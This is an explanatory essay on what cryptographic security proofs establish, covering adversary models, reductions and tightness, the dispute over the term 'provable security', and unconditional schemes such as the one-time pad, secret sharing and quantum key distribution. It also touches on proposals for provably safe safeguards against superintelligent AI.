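# Claims of mathematically provable protection against any intelligence: what security proofs establish and how to judge them

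## What is being claimed when protection is called provable

Provable security is protection that comes with a mathematical proof that attackers will fail. The idea comes from cryptography, the study of mathematical methods for keeping messages private and establishing who sent them. For most of history, cipher makers relied on their own cleverness, and somebody eventually broke all of their ciphers, as Katz and Lindell recount in their textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*. Proofs offered a way out of that cycle. More recently, some researchers have proposed similar proofs for AI safeguards, so that even a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, could not get past them. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is one such effort. Its founders, the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan and the AI safety researcher Adam Tauman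 Kalai, want to work out which guarantees are achievable "under explicit assumptions", as cryptographers did for encryption.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) put the claim more boldly in *Provably safe systems*, which proposed using mathematical proof to control artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people). They wrote, "Regardless of how intelligent a system becomes, it cannot prove a mathematical falsehood", and added that it cannot do what is provably impossible either. In his talk *Provably Safe AI* that December, Tegmark (2023) said that trying to prevent harm is not enough against a superintelligent opponent. He wanted it to be "impossible for the adversary to win", with harms such as a designer pandemic ruled out by the laws of physics.

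Advertisers made similar claims earlier. In November 2001 Larry Ellison, the head of the database company Oracle, launched a campaign with the slogan "Oracle9i. Unbreakable. Can't break it. Can't break in," quoted in The Register's *Oracle security claim to be debunked* (2002). Marc Gower, a marketing director at Oracle, explained in ITWeb's *Unbreakable Oracle* that customers' data "will not be compromised" and that the software would keep running if a server or a whole site failed. Neither promise includes a description of the attacker.

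These are all universal statements, equivalent to "no one will get past this, however clever". The strength of a universal statement depends on whom it covers. "Nobody in this room can lift the piano" is a weak claim if the only people in the room are three toddlers. So before asking whether a claim of provable protection is true, we need to know what "any" covers in "any attacker" or "any intelligence". The word is used in at least three senses, and distinguishing them requires a few terms.

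### Keys, signatures and proofs

The defender is whoever wants to protect something. The attacker, whom cryptographers also call the adversary or the enemy, is whoever wants to defeat the protection. An algorithm is a list of instructions exact enough for a machine to follow.

An encryption algorithm turns a readable message, the plaintext, into a scrambled one, the ciphertext. A key is a secret string of digits that selects one of a vast number of possible scramblings, and whoever holds the right key can reverse it. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) explains that the padlock in a web browser is a sign of encryption. The scrambling method is usually not secret. Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication, assumed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. He called this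 assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", because designers must expect the enemy to find out the method eventually.

A digital signature is meant to let anyone check that a message came from the signer, while preventing everyone else, including the recipient, from forging one. Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, wanted an electronic replacement for the signed paper contract. Their example was a stockbroker who might forge orders from clients to cover up unauthorized trades, or a client who might disown a real order after it lost money. The signer usually keeps one key secret and publishes a matching key that others use to check the signature.

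An axiom is a statement that mathematicians accept without proving it. A theorem is a statement that follows from the axioms by fixed rules, and a proof is the chain of steps that leads there. When every step is written out in full, a simple program can check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the formal language Metamath that is only 300 lines of Python code. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, but the checker only has to go through the finished proof once. Their remark about falsehoods relies on this kind of checking. If the axioms are sound and the checker works, no proof of a false statement will pass, regardless of who or what submits it.

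### Facts about numbers and facts about devices

Seven times thirteen is ninety-one, and no amount of intelligence will change that. But a pocket calculator might fail to show 91 when someone types in 7 × 13, because its battery is flat or someone has swapped its keys. Arithmetic describes the calculator only as far as the calculator works as its designers intended.

A security theorem is a mathematical fact, but people want to rely on it to protect physical devices. Katz and Lindell give the example of encryption schemes that cryptographers had proved secure and engineers then built into smart cards, the chip cards used for payment and identification. Attackers were able to recover the key by measuring how much electricity a card drew while it was encrypting. The proofs were correct, but they treated encryption as a mathematical function and did not cover the card's use of electricity.

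The same gap exists outside cryptography. Katz and Lindell compare it with a problem that Alan Turing faced in the 1930s. Mathematicians can prove that no computer can solve certain problems, but they first need a mathematical definition of a computer. Turing admitted that any argument that his definition matched what people would naturally regard as computing ultimately had to appeal to intuition. Shannon had a similar worry about his own theory, in which the enemy starts out with a probability for each possible message. He remarked that these probabilities, which have a clear meaning with dice and urns, would be too uncertain to mean much for an intercepted conversation between Martian invaders. He placed most practical cases somewhere in between.

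Software adds another gap between the proof and the working system, because a programmer has to turn the mathematics into code. In *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, Boneh and Shoup (2016) warn that one error in the programming, or in the specification (the formal statement of what the program should do), can leave even the most secure system with no security.

### A lock and its hinges

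A combination lock illustrates all of this. Suppose it has three dials with ten digits each, which makes 1,000 combinations, and the owner picked one at random. The lock gives no hint except whether it has opened, and it jams for good after three wrong tries. A thief who works the dials then has at most a 3/1,000 chance of getting in. The proof is that every combination is equally likely to be the right one, and three tries test at most three of the thousand.

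A clever thief has no advantage, because every order of trying the combinations has the same chance of success. A warehouse full of computers would not help either, because there is nothing to calculate.

If the lock instead has twenty dials and no jamming mechanism, it has 10^20 combinations, and a machine that tests a billion per second needs about 3,200 years to try them all. After q different tries, the chance of success is q/10^20. That is close to zero for any realistic number of tries, but a thief with unlimited tries will certainly open the lock. The theorem still covers every possible strategy, but it protects the owner only against thieves who can make a limited number of tries.

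Diffie and Hellman named the two situations, and cryptographers still use their terms. A system is unconditionally secure if it resists attack however much computation the attacker has, and computationally secure if unlimited computation would break it but no feasible amount would. Most encryption in use is computationally secure. The intercepted ciphertext normally contains enough information to determine both the message and the key, so the only obstacle is the work of computing them, and unlike with the twenty-dial lock, there could be a shortcut. For most systems, nobody has proved that no shortcut exists. The theorems therefore start from a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that nobody can solve a given mathematical problem with feasible resources.

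Both calculations about the lock concern only combinations. A thief might unscrew the hinges instead, which does not make the figure of 3/1,000 wrong, but the figure cannot be used to estimate how often that will happen. Cryptographers therefore write down beforehand what attackers may see and do, and what resources they may use. This list is called the adversary model. A security proof is a theorem that every attacker who stays within this model will fail, except with a stated probability, provided that certain stated assumptions hold.

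### What "any intelligence" can mean

One meaning of "any" is any amount of computing power. Shannon asked how secure a cipher is when the enemy has "unlimited time and manpower" to study what he has intercepted. Such an enemy can try every key and run every program that could ever exist, so a theorem that holds against him also holds against any mind that has only the same intercepted material. Sellers often mean "any" in this sense. When Paul McGough released a cipher called Enqpy in June 2026, the announcement, PRZen's *A Foundational Claim in Human Secrecy Goes Public* (2026), promised that an eavesdropper could not single out the true message "no matter how much computation is applied". Pell's *‘Perfect secrecy on-a-chip’ encryption offers unconditional security* reports that the developers of an encryption chip similarly called it unbreakable however computing power develops.

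"Any" can also mean any amount of ingenuity within some limit on computing power, as it does in most of modern cryptography. Katz and Lindell reduce the field's definitions to one pattern, in which "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". The designer may assume something about the attacker's abilities but nothing about how the attacker will use them. Goldreich (2019) explains in *On the Foundations of Cryptography* that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will look for approaches the designer did not envision. Goldreich therefore thinks that only assumptions about the attacker's computational abilities are justified.

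A security proof can cover attacks nobody has thought of yet because it treats the attacker as an algorithm and proves something about all algorithms that run within the limit. The university notes *Formal Models for Cryptography* raise the possibility that human judgment or intuition might fall outside this definition, but set it aside as philosophical because attacks on modern systems are so complex that they have to run as programs anyway. The doubt has less force when the attacker is an AI, since an AI is already a program.

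A proof that starts from a hardness assumption covers every clever attacker only if the assumption is true, and a sufficiently clever attacker might discover that it is false. The proof would still be valid, but it would no longer protect anyone. Some sellers use this possibility to promote their own products. The company Vadium, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier quotes in *The Doghouse*, advertised encryption "immune to the mounting threats posed by breakthroughs in advanced mathematics" and to faster computers. That claim covers an attacker's ingenuity and computing power, but not theft of the key.

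The remaining meaning is any action whatever, including stealing the key. Neither unconditional nor computational security covers every action. Shannon, for example, assumed that the key reaches the receiver by a route that is "supposedly not interceptible", such as a messenger. His theorems remain true if an enemy intercepts the messenger, but they don't cover that case. The same limit applies to EverCrypt, a library of encryption software with proofs that it resists several known types of attack. Jonathan Protzenko, who helped to build it, says in Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography That Is Provably Secure* (2019) that there will always be attacks no one has thought of. The developers cannot prove the library secure against those, he says, because no one knows what they will be.

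Protzenko's claim is compatible with the textbooks' promise of security against strategies that no one has foreseen, although the two seem to conflict. A proof covers unforeseen uses of the abilities on the list, such as a new way of analysing ciphertexts the model already lets the attacker collect. It does not cover an ability that nobody listed. Measuring the electricity that a smart card draws was once such an ability.

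The more ambitious proposals differ on how many assumptions a proof of protection against a superintelligence should make. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater of the research organisation RAND expect such a system to remain subject to the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They hope to build on those limits, but they still want engineers to specify precisely what the attacker can do, and they do not claim that a perfect defence is possible. Tegmark wants the proof to assume only the laws of physics. Every action obeys them, so such a proof would not overlook any means of attack. To write one for a drone or a DNA synthesis machine, someone would first have to describe the machine, its surroundings and the harm in question mathematically. Tegmark and Omohundro believe that people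 can do this, even for social systems, but their critics mostly doubt it.

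## What a security proof states: definition, adversary, assumption and bound

Most security proofs still follow a pattern that Shafi Goldwasser, later one of RESI's founders, and Silvio Micali worked out in the early 1980s. *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982) proposed a cipher that reveals no information about the message, even to someone who knows the algorithm and has the ciphertext. In mental poker, players exchange encrypted messages instead of physical cards. The game would be unfair if the cipher hid the exact card but revealed its colour.

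Two years later Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, announced a proof that extracting any information about the message is "hard on the average" for an adversary with limited computing resources, "under suitable complexity assumptions". That claim has four parts:

- The security definition is the exact statement of what counts as the attacker winning. Here the attacker wins by extracting any information at all about the message.
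- The adversary model here gives the attacker the ciphertext, the algorithm and a limited amount of computation.
- The assumption is whatever the proof takes for granted. Here it is that a particular problem in number theory is intractable.
- The bound limits how often the attacker succeeds. "Hard on the average" is the informal version, and the theorem needs a precise one.

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, credits Goldwasser and Micali with the model behind the vast majority of modern cryptographic proofs. Authors divide the model differently. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, treat the adversary as part of the definition and add an exact description of the protocol as a separate component. The description matters because a theorem about a protocol that checks the values it receives does not apply to a product that skips the check.

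### Choosing a definition

A correct proof can be worthless. Lipton (2010), in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems*, describes a man who believed a certain formula meant that his operating system had no leaks. Lipton proved that every function satisfies the formula, so proving it would have established nothing about the operating system.

Other definitions rule out too little. One requires only that nobody can recover the message from the ciphertext without the key. Communications of the ACM's *What Does Provable Security Mean for Cryptographic Schemes?* calls this a very weak notion of security. A cipher that scrambled the first half of every message and sent the second half in the clear could satisfy it, because nobody could recover the whole message.

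Goldwasser and Micali's stronger requirement is that the ciphertext should not help an attacker with limited computing power to learn anything about the message. Cryptographers usually test this with a game. As Shoup (2004) describes the general method, the adversary plays against a harmless opponent, the challenger, and the definition sets a target for the adversary's chance of winning. For encryption, the game goes like this:

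1. The attacker picks two messages of the same length, such as "attack at dawn" and "attack at dusk".
2. The challenger picks a random key and tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two messages to encrypt.
3. The challenger sends the attacker the ciphertext.
4. The attacker guesses which message it contains.

This definition is strong because it gives the attacker so much. The attacker already knows both messages and lacks only the result of one coin toss. If a cipher leaked the colour of a playing card, an attacker could submit one red card and one black card and win every time. The same method works for any other leak that an attacker can exploit. Cryptographers have proved that a cipher passes this test if and only if it leaks nothing that a limited attacker could use.

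An attacker who ignores the ciphertext and guesses blindly wins half the time. The advantage is how much better than blind guessing an attacker does, on a scale from 0 to 1:

advantage = |2 × (probability of guessing right) − 1|

A win rate of 50% gives an advantage of 0, 51% gives 0.02, and 100% gives 1. An attacker who is always wrong also has an advantage of 1, since reversing the answers would make them all correct. A cipher is secure under this definition if every attacker within the adversary model has an advantage very close to 0. Other games can have a different target win rate. In a signature forgery game it is 0 instead of 50%, because a forger should almost never succeed.

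Even this definition doesn't require a cipher to hide a message's length, because the two messages in the test must be the same length. If the encrypted reply to "Will you sign?" is either "yes" or "no", its length may be enough for an eavesdropper to tell which.

The adversary model can vary while the goal stays the same. In the game above, the attacker sees a single ciphertext. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with the published key, so the attacker can also encrypt any number of other messages for comparison. A stronger attacker can get the receiver to decrypt any ciphertext except the one in the game. The security proof for ElGamal, a well-known public-key scheme, covers attackers who can only encrypt. According to Communications of the ACM, people usually describe the scheme as secure without adding that the guarantee no longer holds for attackers with more information.

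### A reduction worked in full

The proof connects the game to the assumption, usually through a reduction, which turns any successful attack on the system into a solution of a problem believed to be hard. One of the simplest reductions is for a cipher that encrypts a single message.

The cipher uses a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose it stretches 128 bits (zeros and ones) into a million. The sender and receiver share the seed as their key. To encrypt, the sender places the message alongside the long string and flips each message bit that lines up with a 1. If the message is 1011 and the string begins 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver produces the same string from the seed and flips the same bits back.

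The assumption is that nobody can feasibly tell the generator's output from truly random bits. An algorithm that tries to tell them apart is called a distinguisher. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers "generator" when given the generator's output and when given a truly random string. A distinguisher with unlimited computing power could run the generator on all 2^128 seeds and look for a match, so the assumption can hold only for attackers with limited resources.

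Now suppose that somebody has an attacker, A, that wins the encryption game with advantage α. We can use A to build a distinguisher, D:

1. D receives a long string and has to decide where it came from.
2. D starts A, playing the part of the challenger, and A picks two messages.
3. D tosses a coin to choose one of the messages, encrypts it with the string and gives A the ciphertext.
4. If A guesses the message correctly, D answers "generator". Otherwise D answers "random".

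If the string came from the generator, A is playing exactly the game it is good at. It guesses right with probability 1/2 + α/2 (if A is wrong more often than right, D reverses its guesses). If the string is truly random, each message bit has been flipped or left alone by the equivalent of a fair coin toss, so every ciphertext is equally likely whichever message D chose. A can then only guess blindly, and it is right with probability 1/2. The difference between these probabilities is D's advantage:

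advantage of D = (1/2 + α/2) − 1/2 = α/2

So attacker A's advantage against the cipher is twice D's advantage against the generator. If A won 60% of its games, its advantage would be 0.2 and D's would be 0.1. D takes barely longer to run than A, since it adds only a coin toss and some bit flipping.

An attacker's advantage against the cipher is at most twice the best advantage that any distinguisher with about the same running time has against the generator. For example, if no distinguisher with a given running time has an advantage above 2^-80, no attacker with about the same running time has an advantage above 2^-79.

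This argument doesn't depend on how A works. Even if A used a method nobody has thought of yet, D would still run it and copy its success.

The theorem also covers only one message per seed. If a sender reuses the seed, an eavesdropper can find out where the two messages differ. The theorem assumes a good generator, and nobody has proved that one exists.

Barthe gives the general form of such statements. For every adversary against the scheme, there is a solver for the hard problem. The adversary's chance of winning is at most some function of the solver's chance of success, and the solver's running time is at most some function of the adversary's. Ideally, the two chances are almost equal and so are the two running times, in which case cryptographers call the reduction tight.

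### Bounds with numbers and bounds without them

Cryptographers write bounds in two ways. A concrete bound gives specific numbers, such as "an attacker who runs for 2^80 steps has an advantage of at most 2^-40". An asymptotic bound describes what happens as keys get longer. The attacker's running time can grow no faster than some polynomial in the key length n, such as n^3. The advantage must be negligible, meaning it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n^2, 1/n^3 and so on for every power of n. For example, 2^-n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not.

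An asymptotic theorem applies only "eventually", as keys get longer, so it does not establish the security of any particular key length, including those used in practice.

The security proof for the Blum-Blum-Shub pseudorandom generator assumes that factoring large numbers is hard. The generator produces a few bits at each step, and some authors read an asymptotic theorem as permission to take 9 bits per step when it works with a 768-bit number. Koblitz and Menezes put those values into the two best concrete theorems. One guaranteed security only against attackers whose running time is less than a huge negative number, and the other only against attackers who run for a tiny fraction of one step. No such attackers exist, so neither theorem offers any protection at that size.

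### What a reduction loses

The reduction for the cipher loses a factor of 2, and many others lose far more. Suppose a reduction turns an attack that takes time T and succeeds with probability ε into a solution that takes time T' and succeeds with probability ε'. Koblitz and Menezes define the tightness gap as T'ε/(Tε'), which is roughly how many times as much work the solution takes as the attack.

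Cryptographers measure the work an attack requires in bits of security, where n bits means that the best known attack takes about 2^n steps. If the hard problem takes 2^128 steps and the proof loses a factor of 2^40, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2^128/2^40 = 2^88 steps, or 88 bits of security. A 128-bit guarantee would require a version of the problem that takes 2^168 steps, which usually means longer keys and slower software.

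| What the reduction loses | What a 128-bit assumption then guarantees |
|---|---|
| A factor of 2, as for the cipher above | 127 bits |
| A factor of 2^20 | 108 bits |
| A factor of 2^40 | 88 bits |
| The solution takes the square of the attack's running time | 64 bits |
| A factor of 2^504 | Nothing |

The last figure comes from lattice-based encryption, which designers hope will resist quantum computers. Its supporters point to a theorem by Oded Regev that relates the problem behind such schemes to the hardest cases of another lattice problem. The cryptographer Chris Peikert described reductions of this type as a "hard-and-fast guarantee". Koblitz and Menezes report a calculation that put the gap at 2^504 for reasonable parameter sizes. The theorem is still true at those sizes, but it cannot be used to estimate how long an attack would take.

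A loose reduction does not show that a system is weak, because somebody may yet find a tighter one, but sometimes there is an attack that matches the loss. *Another look at tightness* (Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar, 2012) gives an example for message authentication codes, which are short tags that people with a shared key attach to messages to show that nobody has altered them. A natural proof extends security from one user to many but loses a factor equal to the number of users, and an attack gets faster by the same factor. With about a million users, the attack lowers the security level by 20 bits.

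MQDSS is a signature scheme that its designers submitted to the US government's competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. They had an asymptotic reduction, but acknowledged that it could not support any statement about specific parameters. They chose parameters for 128 bits of security based on the fastest known attacks on the underlying problem. In August 2019, as Koblitz and Menezes recount, Daniel Kales and Greg Zaverucha published an attack that is consistent with the proof but forges a signature in about 2^95 steps, roughly 8.6 billion times less work than the designers had intended.

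A bound can also be overestimated by considering only ordinary attackers. In 2006, Mihir Bellare published a theorem about NMAC, a method of authenticating messages. His reduction uses a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody can feasibly find. To be consistent, the assumption must then hold against attackers who are given equally unfindable information, and such attackers do much better than ordinary ones. Bellare had inferred that one version of NMAC was secure for up to 2^60 queries, but Koblitz and Menezes calculated that the theorem supports at most 2^30.

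Even so, tightness is an unreliable guide to which of two designs is better. Koblitz and Menezes describe a type of encryption in which users can share one elliptic curve (the mathematical object the system calculates with) or each choose their own. A certain tight reduction is easy to find if they share a curve, but nobody knows one if they don't. It would be odd to conclude from this that keys are safer when they all depend on the same curve. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, call the handling of large tightness gaps "a vexing issue" and complain that leading researchers often don't take it seriously enough.

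### Why "provable security" misleads

In *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, Damgård defends this approach but gives four reasons for thinking its name is misleading.

The most basic criticism of security proofs is that they do not prove security, because they start from hardness assumptions that nobody has proved. Damgård therefore prefers the term "security reduction".

The amount lost in the reduction still matters once the proof is done, although the name "provable security" suggests that the work is over. Damgård considers a problem that takes 2^80 steps to solve. With a tight reduction, an attack on the system also takes about 2^80 steps, or 38 million years on a machine doing a billion steps per second. If the reduction squares the running time, the proof guarantees only that an attack takes about 2^40 steps, which the same machine can do in 18 minutes.

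The problem that a proof assumes is hard should be simple, natural and well studied. A designer can always invent a complicated problem that closely resembles the task of breaking the system, but the theorem then amounts to little more than "the system is secure under the assumption that it is secure".

Finally, every proof holds only within its adversary model, so a protocol can be secure in one model and insecure in another.

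### The dispute over what proofs are worth

The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes accept all of this but draw a harsher conclusion. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2004), they argued that the theorem-and-proof format of pure mathematics is often of limited relevance to cryptography and frequently leads to confusing and misleading papers. Goldreich answered in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that these claims were "utterly wrong" and that this should be obvious. In 2007 Koblitz made the case to a wider audience of mathematicians in *The uneasy relationship between mathematics and cryptography*, published in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. Several prominent researchers, including Jonathan Katz, wrote letters in reply. In *My take on the Koblitz affair*, Aaronson (2007) joked that computer scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt that mathematicians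 once reserved for physicists, and recommended Damgård's paper as the best place to start.

Koblitz and Menezes object partly to the word "proof", which to most people suggests complete certainty and a technical text that only specialists could question. They prefer "argument", which an educated outsider might try to follow and challenge. They think a claimed proof can create a false sense of security and discourage further study of a protocol, since testing something already proved secure seems pointless.

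Boaz Barak replied in a *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS* (2007) that security proofs are standard mathematical proofs, no more over-hyped than proofs in calculus. Goldreich wrote in a letter to the *Notices* (2007) that published proofs had rarely turned out to contain errors, and that the cases where they had showed the need to verify proofs carefully, because proofs are the only way to tell facts from conjectures. He also accused Koblitz of confusing proofs with what they prove.

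Barak is right about the theorems. "If this problem is hard, no attacker in this class succeeds" is an ordinary mathematical statement that is either true or false. But Koblitz and Menezes mostly object to what people infer from the theorems, and they have good evidence. The users of Blum-Blum-Shub had a true theorem but took a number from it that it did not support, and Bellare, an expert on this question, overestimated what his own result guaranteed. Customers who read the words "provably secure" will make worse mistakes than specialists do.

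The best argument for security proofs is that they improve on the older practice, described by Katz and Lindell, in which designers trusted a scheme if they could not break it themselves. A definition replaces that judgment with a precise question, and a reduction identifies the problem to study to answer it. Thousands of people can then work on one well-known problem, such as factoring, instead of a few people looking at each new product.

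Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an older version of PKCS#1, a standard for RSA encryption, by exploiting a flaw in the protocol around RSA without solving the RSA problem itself. Damgård argues that even a loose reduction from RSA to the protocol would have ruled out this flaw, provided the model included this kind of attack. He adds that design errors usually let attackers get around the hard problem in this way.

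Whether a loose reduction is useful depends on the size of the loss. With a loss of 2^40, an attack that took 2^20 steps would give a way to solve the hard problem in 2^60 steps. If experts are confident that the problem takes 2^128 steps, they can rule out such an attack. With a loss of 2^504, even an instant attack would only give a solution that takes about 2^504 steps, so the reduction rules out no attacks at practical sizes. Damgård's point therefore holds for moderate losses, and Koblitz and Menezes are right that it fails for some of the theorems people cite.

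Supporters have also overstated what security proofs establish. Koblitz and Menezes quote Victor Shoup's claim from two decades earlier that proofs essentially "rule out all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined", so that an attacker has to solve the underlying problem, "Period". They write that history has repeatedly proved him wrong. Shoup's claim is close to what the cipher reduction above achieves against attackers inside the model, but it is false for working systems, for the reasons Damgård gives.

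By 2019 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Koblitz and Menezes agreed with Katz that rejecting these proofs for falling short of pure mathematics would be snobbery. They accepted that proofs exclude whole categories of attack, so that testers can concentrate on the rest, and that an obstacle in a proof sometimes reveals a weakness in the design. They still wanted cryptographers to give up the term "provable security", which Damgård doesn't like either.

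Koblitz and Menezes still disagree with Damgård about whether designers should aim for proofs from the start. They warn that changes made for the sake of a proof often complicate a protocol and can expose it to attacks outside the model. Damgård replies that an ingredient that looks superfluous might stop an attack nobody has noticed. His example is an eavesdropper who records all the encrypted traffic on a network and then breaks into some of the computers, choosing each target based on what the previous ones revealed. When Damgård wrote, nobody had proved that standard encryption limits such an attacker to the messages sent to those computers, although this seems obvious. A special kind of encryption did have a proof, but it was much slower and needed new keys for every message. Practitioners went on using the standard kind, and Damgård saw nothing wrong with that as long as they understood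 the risk.

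## Unconditional security: guarantees that hold against unlimited computing power

If the sender and receiver in the worked reduction above share a truly random string as long as the message, they can use it instead of a pseudorandom generator and avoid the unproven assumption that comes with one. Shannon proved in 1949 that this method, the one-time pad, hides the message even from an enemy with unlimited computing power. His theory grew out of a confidential report he wrote in 1945 (Diffie, 2015).

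### Perfect secrecy

A cipher has perfect secrecy if the ciphertext never gives Shannon's enemy a reason to revise the starting probability of any message. For every message and every ciphertext that can occur,

probability of the message, given the ciphertext = probability of the message beforehand

Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is "dawn" and a 30% chance that it is "dusk". Reading a perfectly secret ciphertext should leave those probabilities unchanged. But no cipher can stop a brilliant analyst from working out from troop movements that "dawn" is 99% likely.

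The one-time pad achieves this with a key made of random letters. The sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 to Z = 25 and adds the key to the message letter by letter, starting again from 0 after 25. With the key MRHV, the D of DAWN becomes 3 + 12 = 15, which is P, and the whole word becomes PRDI. The receiver subtracts the key to get DAWN back.

An enemy who intercepts PRDI and tries other keys will find other messages:

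| Message | Key that turns it into PRDI |
|---|---|
| DAWN | MRHV |
| DUSK | MXLY |
| NOON | CDPV |
| STAY | XYDK |

The table could include every four-letter string, because subtracting any four-letter message from PRDI gives exactly one key. There are 26^4 = 456,976 keys, all equally likely, so whatever the message was, it had a 1/456,976 chance of becoming PRDI. Evidence that is equally likely under every hypothesis can't favour any of them, so seeing PRDI doesn't change the probability the enemy assigns to each message.

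An enemy with unlimited computing power can list all 456,976 candidates, but even unlimited intelligence won't help them choose one, because nothing about PRDI distinguishes the real message from the rest. In the encryption game from the previous section, every attacker has an advantage of exactly 0, and the proof needs no hardness assumption.

### What perfect secrecy costs

Shannon also proved that any perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Every message must still be possible after the enemy intercepts a ciphertext, so for each message there must be a key that turns it into that ciphertext. These keys must all be different, because if one key turned two messages into the same ciphertext, the receiver couldn't tell which message the sender meant.

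If a cipher has 1,000 possible messages and only 999 keys, an enemy can decrypt the ciphertext with every key and rule out at least one message. Ruling out one message in a thousand hardly matters, but most ciphers have far fewer keys than possible messages. A one-megabyte file is one of 2^8,000,000 possible files. Trying every 128-bit key leaves at most 2^128 candidates, and usually only one of them makes sense.

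A 128-bit key can perfectly hide only 128 bits, or about 16 characters of ordinary text. A one-terabyte backup needs a one-terabyte pad, which has to reach the receiver by a route the enemy can't observe. A company of 1,000 people would need 499,500 pads to give every pair its own. A first-time visitor to an online shop doesn't share a pad with it. The method suits people who can meet in advance or send a trusted courier, such as a government and its embassies, and most other users settle for computational security. No future discovery can shorten the key that perfect secrecy requires, so any claim that a product gives long messages perfect secrecy with a short key contradicts a theorem.

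### Sharing secrets and catching forgers

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir used a similar argument to divide a secret among several people. Suppose the secret is 7 and the arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 10, starting again from 0 after 10. The owner picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line y = 7 + 5x. The first person receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 12 and wraps around to 1. The second receives 6 and the third receives 0.

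Any two people with shares can reconstruct the line and read off the secret at x = 0. One person alone has a single point, and exactly one line connects it to each of the 11 possible secrets. All slopes are equally likely, so the point gives no information about the secret. Curves with more random coefficients allow higher thresholds. For example, seven directors could hold shares of a master key so that any four can recover it, while any three learn nothing, however much computing power they have. The theorem doesn't cover four directors conspiring, or one handing in a false share.

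The pad also doesn't detect tampering. An enemy who knows that PRDI means DAWN can replace it with PLZF, which the receiver will decrypt as DUSK. The theorem about secrecy still holds despite this attack.

The sender can attach a one-time authentication tag that lets the receiver detect such changes. The sender and receiver share two random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1, where p is a prime. The tag for message m is a × m + b, wrapping around at p. With p = 11, a = 3 and b = 5, message 4 gives 3 × 4 + 5 = 17, which wraps around to a tag of 6.

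A forger who sees message 4 with tag 6 can work out that b = 6 − 4a. That leaves 11 possible keys, one for each value of a, all equally likely. To pass off message 5 as genuine, the forger needs the tag 5a + b, which equals a + 6. This takes a different value for each of the 11 keys, so every guess has a 1/11 chance of being right. The same argument gives 1/p for any prime p. If p is 2^127 − 1, the best possible forger succeeds with a probability of about 6 × 10^-39, the same as someone picking a tag at random.

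Authentication also needs a much shorter key than secrecy does. A variant of this method splits a long message into L blocks, and the forger's chance is at most L/p. With the same prime, two secret numbers of 127 bits each can protect a message of a million blocks, about 16 megabytes, and leave a forger a chance of at most 6 × 10^-33. But the sender must not use the same pair of numbers for a second message, because two tags can be enough for a forger to work out both numbers.

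### A pad used twice

Even with a tag attached, the pad doesn't hide a message's length, when it was sent or where it was going. A burst of traffic between an army's headquarters and one border post may reveal a plan even if nobody decrypts the messages.

The proof also assumes that the key is random and stays secret. Every possible key must be equally likely, which isn't true when people type letters "at random". The key must be delivered without anyone else reading it, and both sides must destroy it after use, because an enemy who recorded the ciphertext years ago can decrypt it with a surviving copy of the key.

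Above all, nobody may use a page twice. If the sender also encrypts NOON with the key MRHV, the result is ZFVI. Both ciphertexts end in I, so the enemy knows that the two messages end in the same letter. More generally, subtracting one ciphertext from the other cancels the key and leaves the difference between the messages. Shannon's bound implies that some information had to leak, because the two messages together have eight letters and the key has only four.

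The Soviet Union made this mistake on a large scale during the Second World War. Its diplomats and intelligence officers encrypted their cables with one-time pads, but in early 1942 the centre that made the pads printed duplicates of some 35,000 pages and bound them into different books. American codebreakers began studying the cables in 1943, in a project later called Venona. By the time it ended in 1980, they had read about 3,000 cables at least in part and had helped to expose Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had passed on secrets of the atomic bomb. The work was slow because the Soviets had also converted their messages into code numbers before adding the pad.

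The clerks who sent the cables could follow the rules perfectly and still be exposed, because each used every page of the book once but could not know that someone else's book contained the same page.

### Making keys with light

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is an attempt to replace the courier with physics. Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published the best-known version in 1984. It uses photons, single particles of light, and works roughly like this:

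1. The sender picks random bits and encodes each one in the polarisation of a photon, choosing at random between two encodings.
2. The receiver measures each photon, also choosing an encoding at random. The right choice gives the right bit, and the wrong choice gives a random one.
3. They announce publicly which encodings they used, but not the bits, and discard the photons for which their choices differed.
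4. They compare a sample of the remaining bits. An eavesdropper who measured the photons on the way had to guess the encodings too, and wrong guesses disturb the photons. If there are too many errors, the users throw everything away.
5. Otherwise they compress the uncompared bits into a shorter key, which removes whatever the eavesdropper might have learned.

An eavesdropper who measures every photon and sends on a replacement causes errors in about a quarter of the compared bits. The chance that a comparison of 100 bits shows no errors is then (3/4)^100, or about 3 × 10^-13. Security proofs for QKD also cover every other strategy that quantum theory allows.

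The chance of a security failure is never zero, since an eavesdropper might guess every encoding correctly. *Defining Security in Quantum Key Distribution* (Ferradini, Sandfuchs and colleagues, 2025) interprets the bound in these proofs, ε, as the maximum probability of such a failure. These probabilities add up over many keys, so with an ε of 10^-10, somebody who makes a new key every second for a year has a total risk of up to about 0.3%.

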